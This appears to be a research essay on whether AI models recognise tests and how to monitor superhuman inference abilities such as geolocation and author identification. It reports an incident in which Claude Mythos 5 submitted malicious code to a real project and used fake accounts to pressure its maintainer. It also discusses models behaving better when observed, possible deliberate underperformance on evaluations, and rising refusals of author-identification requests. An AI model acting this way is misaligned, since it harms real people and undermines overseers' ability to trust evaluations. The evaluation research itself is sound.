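An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can recognise a test and still misread its situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

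In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The original run was a test, but the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its stated belief that nobody would get hurt cannot fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

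UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in replays and said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they were better trained, or because they behave better when they suspect they are being observed. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which mattered more, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Comparing old models with new ones cannot settle the disagreement, because both factors changed at once. METR (2026) has a similar worry about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it saw reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

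Experiments that change only what a model is told give clearer but more modest results. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weights models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. Both additions may simply have made the models more careful, so the first drop is not clear evidence that models behave better because they are being tested.

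Unexpectedly, the models that were best at spotting tests changed their behaviour least when the framing changed, with a correlation of −0.79. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two other studies that found limited effects. In one, only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 percent, and in the other, remarks about testing had little influence on what models did. So recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, though it may in some models and settings.

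### More realistic tests

If a model cannot tell a test from real use, it has no basis for treating the two differently. Souly and colleagues worked towards this by collecting records of how AISI's own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and comparing them with tests in a similar setting. The models they tested could not reliably tell these tests from real use. A later model may find cues that these models missed, so evaluators would have to repeat the check with each generation.

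Another method, from the OpenAI researchers Williams, Raymond and Carroll, takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. The requests therefore come from real users rather than researchers, but the earlier replies still come from another model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the identity of the original model still accounted for about 10% of the variation in judgements.

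Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during tests and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model called Beam did so about as often in most of its developer's safety tests as in real use. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. A model that suspects everything, like Model B, would also mention being tested during real use, so the comparison helps developers avoid mistaking its suspicion for skill. The report acknowledges that the comparison cannot detect unspoken suspicion.

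A realistic test environment cannot remove every cue, because the task itself can suggest a test. Souly and colleagues note that many of the dangers they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A model put in sole charge of such work has good reason to suspect a test, even if details such as untidy file names look realistic.

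## How far does the record carry over to inferences that matter for safety?

AI systems will probably pass experts at some inferences that nobody has measured, but the record so far cannot tell us which ones or when. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. AI systems have passed the top experts, or come close, at several tasks that depend on combining weak cues.
2. They did so because they know more than any one person, weight cues consistently and learn from far more examples.
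3. Those advantages are general, so they should help with other tasks of the same kind.
4. We should therefore expect AI systems to pass people at similar inferences that nobody trained them for or measured, such as recognising an author or reading a person's intentions.

AI has fewer real successes than the argument implies. Purpose-built systems have reliably outperformed top players at locating Street View scenes, and teams of AI systems have matched professional forecasters. It is unclear whether machines have surpassed the best face examiners or the best readers of mammograms, and radiologists still did better on difficult scans in 2026. All these tasks have checkable answers, so the record probably overstates how well AI does at other inferences.

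### Which advantages are general

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) explains why a model that learns from people's answers can outperform them. People answer the same question differently from day to day, and a model that always gives the same answer avoids this noise. It can also draw on specialist knowledge from many fields. Both advantages should help with any subject that many people have written about. But consistency alone adds little. Goldberg's formulas agreed with the diagnoses only slightly better than the psychologists they copied.

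The advantage of having many labelled examples applies much less widely. PIGEON and Google's 2016 system for eye disease each learned from more than 100,000 labelled pictures. No comparable collection of conversations records what each speaker secretly wanted. If AI needed such labels, the argument would fail for many of the inferences that matter for safety.

General-purpose models can learn to infer some hidden facts without labels, because these facts help them predict text. *Truesight* gives the example of an economist, a schoolchild and a Ukrainian engineer, who would each continue a sentence differently. A model that predicts the next word well must learn to tell such writers apart. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes models trained only to predict text as strongly superhuman at telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. This is better evidence that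 models can learn such inferences without labels than o3's skill with photographs, which OpenAI may have trained directly.

If this explanation is right, we should expect models to be good at inferring facts that affect what comes next in ordinary text. The writer's identity, location and goals often affect it. Whether a speaker is lying probably affects it less reliably, because many conversations end before anyone finds out.

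### Do abilities rise together?

If scores on different tasks rise together, measured abilities can help us predict unmeasured ones. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly do rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The share was only about half in the more varied collection used for Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and 39% in *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models tasks like those psychologists give people.

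These shares are easier to interpret as correlations. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the main dimension accounts for

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten tests, a share of 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two come from different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

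Even with a correlation of 0.73 between two tests, predicting a model's score on one from its score on the other leaves large errors. Knowing the other score reduces the typical error to √(1 − r²) of what it would otherwise be, or about 68% when r = 0.73. The table applies this formula to three published correlations. The results are approximate because these are rank correlations.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Error that remains |
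|---|---|---|
| Placing scenes and finding objects, Mao and colleagues | 0.39 | 92% |
| Two typical benchmarks, Epoch AI | 0.73 | 68% |
| A typical benchmark and Epoch AI's general index | 0.90 | 44% |

The last row is too favourable, because the index already includes the benchmarks it is compared with. The first row is the biggest problem for the argument, because both tasks used the same Street View environment. GPT-5.4 came third of 23 models at placing one set of scenes but tied for 18th at finding, reading and counting nearby objects. Mao and colleagues conclude that knowledge and exploration are only weakly related. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.69. Many models also scored zero because they ran out of steps or declined to answer, which could hide a closer link between the underlying abilities.

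Correlations can also look stronger than they are when a study covers many years. Models from 2025 do better than models from 2019 at almost everything, so any two abilities that improved over that time will be correlated, even if training one does nothing for the other. When Krakauer looked at shorter periods, the main dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, too few to establish a decline.

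Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs many tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, but only in the deep world would models get better at an inference that nobody trains them for. The argument from past successes therefore depends heavily on which world we are in.

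There is evidence for both. Epoch AI's second dimension mostly separated OpenAI's models from Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. This suggests that a developer's priorities matter, though the dimension was only borderline significant. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that data on more than 4,000 models fitted a general ability plus a separate skill for each benchmark, and that progress on one benchmark sometimes went with decline on another. The main dimension in *CogBattery* was closely related to model size, which supports the idea of a general ability. But it explained less of the variation than the main dimension did in the studies of standard benchmarks, as we would expect if scores on those benchmarks agree partly because developers train for them.

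One ability can also improve from one model to another while a different ability gets worse. Anthropic had its models write flight software for a simulated drone, and Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of launches, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at working out where photographs were taken. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, a test of 200 photographs, o3 had a median error of 83 km, compared with 163 km for the newer GPT-5.4 and 157 km for the newer GPT-5.5.

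Even if all of a model's abilities rose together, they would reach the human level at different times, because people are much better at some tasks than at others. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places models on the same scales as nine levels of human skill. In August 2026, the best models were above every human level on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles. The puzzle result may already be out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in November. The human levels are also uncertain, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. But the study shows why we cannot use a general index to predict when models will pass experts at a task on which no expert has been tested.

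### Inferences without an exact answer

A photograph has one true location, but a person may have several intentions at once, misreport them or not fully know them. This makes it hard both to train a model to read intentions and to show that it has learned to do so.

Some methods draw out a model's knowledge without giving it labelled answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests make these methods look better than they are, partly because every test question has a well-defined answer. In an experiment from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked a model which of two poems was better. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with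 quality. The method could therefore help a model infer people's intentions only if the model already has a suitable concept of them.

The lack of an exact answer limits measurement more than ability, so a model could become very good at reading intentions without anyone being able to prove it. Experimenters can create a test they can score by assigning hidden aims, for example by telling one negotiator to stall and asking judges to identify which one. But people acting out an assigned aim may give different cues from people pursuing their own.

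### The chimp and the helicopter

Scott Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten post about o3 that an ability can look impossible to those who lack it. A chimp in a tree may feel safe from people because it cannot imagine arrows, ladders or helicopters. Some writers think we are in the same position relative to a much smarter AI. Sceptics reply that the step from chimp to human may have been a one-time change. They argue that people can imagine starships without being able to build them, so we might not be baffled if a smarter mind built one. Alexander wrote that watching o3 work out where photographs were taken was the first time he felt like the chimp looking at the helicopter.

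He then qualified this by saying that o3 seemed to use cues that people can understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky, and that it failed when a picture held too little information. A reader, Alex Zavoluk, also objected that ordinary people underrate top players. Zavoluk said that Trevor Rainbolt, the professional who lost to PIGEON, could match o3's guesses five times in a row, each within seconds, while talking about something else (Astral Codex Ten).

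Alexander replied that if Rainbolt really can work out where a picture of plain blue sky was taken, he is as far beyond the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp. If so, Alexander argued, people who had not expected this of a human should expect even bigger surprises from a superintelligence. He admitted that he could not tell how selectively Rainbolt's clips had been chosen.

People can learn much of what o3 does, so comparing it to a helicopter that a chimp will never understand goes too far. Players can learn which countries use which bollards, and ophthalmologists learned in about 15 minutes to see some of the differences between men's and women's retinas. The comparison fits predicting race from X-rays better, since nobody has identified the cue. Still, o3 shows that untrained people badly underestimate how much can be inferred from a picture. The same is probably true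 of text, since few writers would expect 125 unpublished words to identify them. Asking the best experts or training a purpose-built system is a better way to find out what can be inferred than relying on intuition.

### Abilities that nobody has looked for

People had been using o3 for about two weeks before Kelsey Piper drew attention to how well it could work out where photographs were taken. The ability had gone unnoticed because hardly anyone had asked o3 to do this. Piper's long prompt became famous, but it does not seem to have been necessary. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, o3's median error was 102 km with her prompt and 83 km with a plain request, and it placed almost the same number of photographs within 25 km either way.

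In other cases, simply asking a model a question does not bring out its full ability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that the training that turns a language model into a commercial product did not fully bring out its ability to infer a blogger's gender. Models may also have an ability but decline to use it. On the 80 street scenes that Mao and colleagues chose themselves, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 often responded that they did not know. When they answered, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points, more than GPT-5.4, which answered every time and averaged 4,221. They may have answered only the easier scenes, but their overall scores of 1,243 and 1,547 understate their skill.

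Prompting can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, as *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out. The paper proposes replacing the prompt's words with numbers and training those numbers to get the best performance from the model. This requires a supply of correct answers and access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. There is also no clear point at which to stop looking for hidden abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a technique discovered after a model's release may reveal that the model's safeguards were inadequate.

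AI can also surpass experts without anyone noticing, because no experts have taken the same test. None have been tested on Anthropic's photographs, and apparently none on author identification or evaluation awareness. In such cases, the first sign that models have overtaken people may be a privacy breach or a misleading safety test.

### A monitor for early warning

The history of geolocation suggests how to get earlier warning. A monitoring team could test every new release on a fixed set of items, score it on a continuous scale, and compare it with experts who took the same test under equal conditions. The team should also set the score that triggers a warning well below the experts' scores.

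Parts of this already exist. GeoBench, which Epoch AI tracks, has fixed maps and distance scores, though it tested some expensive models on as few as 20 pictures per map. For a benchmark based on the game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI plots models' scores over time alongside those of the average and the best human players. It also plots each model's score against the score predicted from its general ability. A model that scores far above that prediction has an unusual strength, which is what a monitor should look for.

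SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that Piper had her own simple way to monitor author identification: she kept several secret tests and revealed each one only when a model passed it. In one, she gave models 1,000 unpublished words and asked who had written them. They usually gave flattering wrong answers until Claude Opus 4.7 named her in April 2026. The Argument reports that on the 125-word text, ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both of whom write about similar subjects. A test that recorded the probability each model assigned to Piper might have shown that they were getting close.

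### Working it through for author identification

Suppose a monitoring team recruits 100 people who have published almost nothing and pays each of them to write seven short essays on set topics. Three of each person's essays serve as writing samples and the other four as test items, which gives 400 items. For each item, a judge sees the essay and the samples of ten candidates, one of whom wrote it. Everyone writes on the same topics, so the topic does not reveal the author.

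*Truesight*, a proposal that nobody had carried out when it appeared, recommends adding altered copies of the essays, with names hidden, sentences shuffled or wording changed, to help show which cues a model uses. It also recommends a separate set of texts by well-known authors to measure recognition, and a baseline from an older program that counts common words and punctuation.

Each judge divides 100% among the ten candidates. The loss is −ln(p), averaged over all the essays, where p is the probability the judge gives to the true author. Lower is better, and giving every candidate 10% results in a loss of 2.30. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure shows improvement even when a model still ranks someone else first. For example, raising the true author's probability from 5% to 15% cuts the loss from 3.00 to 1.90.

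Forensic linguists should take the same test as the AI, with the same samples and no web search for either. If ten linguists each judged 40 essays, the best score would partly reflect luck. If all ten were equally skilled and the loss varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 1, the best would still appear about 0.24 better than average. The team should therefore give the top few a second set of essays and use those scores as the expert level.

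The table shows invented results for three releases of a model. The last column is e^(−loss), the probability a release would have to assign to the true author every time to get the same loss.

| Judge | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.30 | 10% |
| First release | 2.10 | 12% |
| Second release | 1.90 | 15% |
| Third release | 1.70 | 18% |
| Best linguists | 1.20 | 30% |

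The warning level should leave room for one unusually large improvement and for measurement error. If the largest improvement ever seen between releases of similar models is 0.4 and the margin of error is 0.1, then

warning level = 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.7

The third release reaches this level. If each later release lowers the loss by another 0.2, the next three losses will be 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1, so models will pass the linguists three releases after the warning. At one release every six months, that leaves about 18 months to prepare. A single drop of 0.4 would shorten this to a year.

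Geolocation shows that a warning level may need to be set far below expert performance. Mythos Preview's median error was about a fifth of Opus 5's. For a warning to come before a jump that large brought models to the Champions' 151 km, the level would have to be about 740 km. Sonnet 5, at 384 km, would already have triggered it. A level this far below the experts will sometimes trigger a warning years early, so it should lead to closer testing and preparation, not automatically to a ban. If the experts are only slightly better than guessing, there may be no room for a useful warning level. With linguists at 1.9, the same calculation gives 2.4, which is worse than guessing.

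The team should report refusals separately. If a model with a loss of 1.7 refused half the items and the team scored each refusal as a guess, its average loss would be 2.0, which would not trigger the warning. This could easily happen with author identification, since Claude Opus 4.8 refused such requests far more often than its predecessor. A reader of *Claude doesn't know who you are* noted that the model also did worse on some unrelated benchmarks and suggested that it had become less capable. Counting only correct names would not distinguish refusals from lower ability. Using both a fixed prompt, for comparison, and the best prompt found on practice essays would also help separate the two.

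The essays have to stay private. GIJN reports that Bellingcat dropped five of its 25 test photographs because an earlier article had shown them. Sending essays to a commercial model also exposes them to its developer, so the team should keep some in reserve and use them only occasionally. If the team has to replace the others, it should run several older models on both the old and new essays.

The same design could track how well models recognise tests, with researchers who write evaluations serving as the experts. But a model that is good at this may realise that it is being tested here too and deliberately do badly. Developers could check for this by briefly training a copy of the model on practice items with known answers, then seeing whether its score on new items rises far more than that training should allow.
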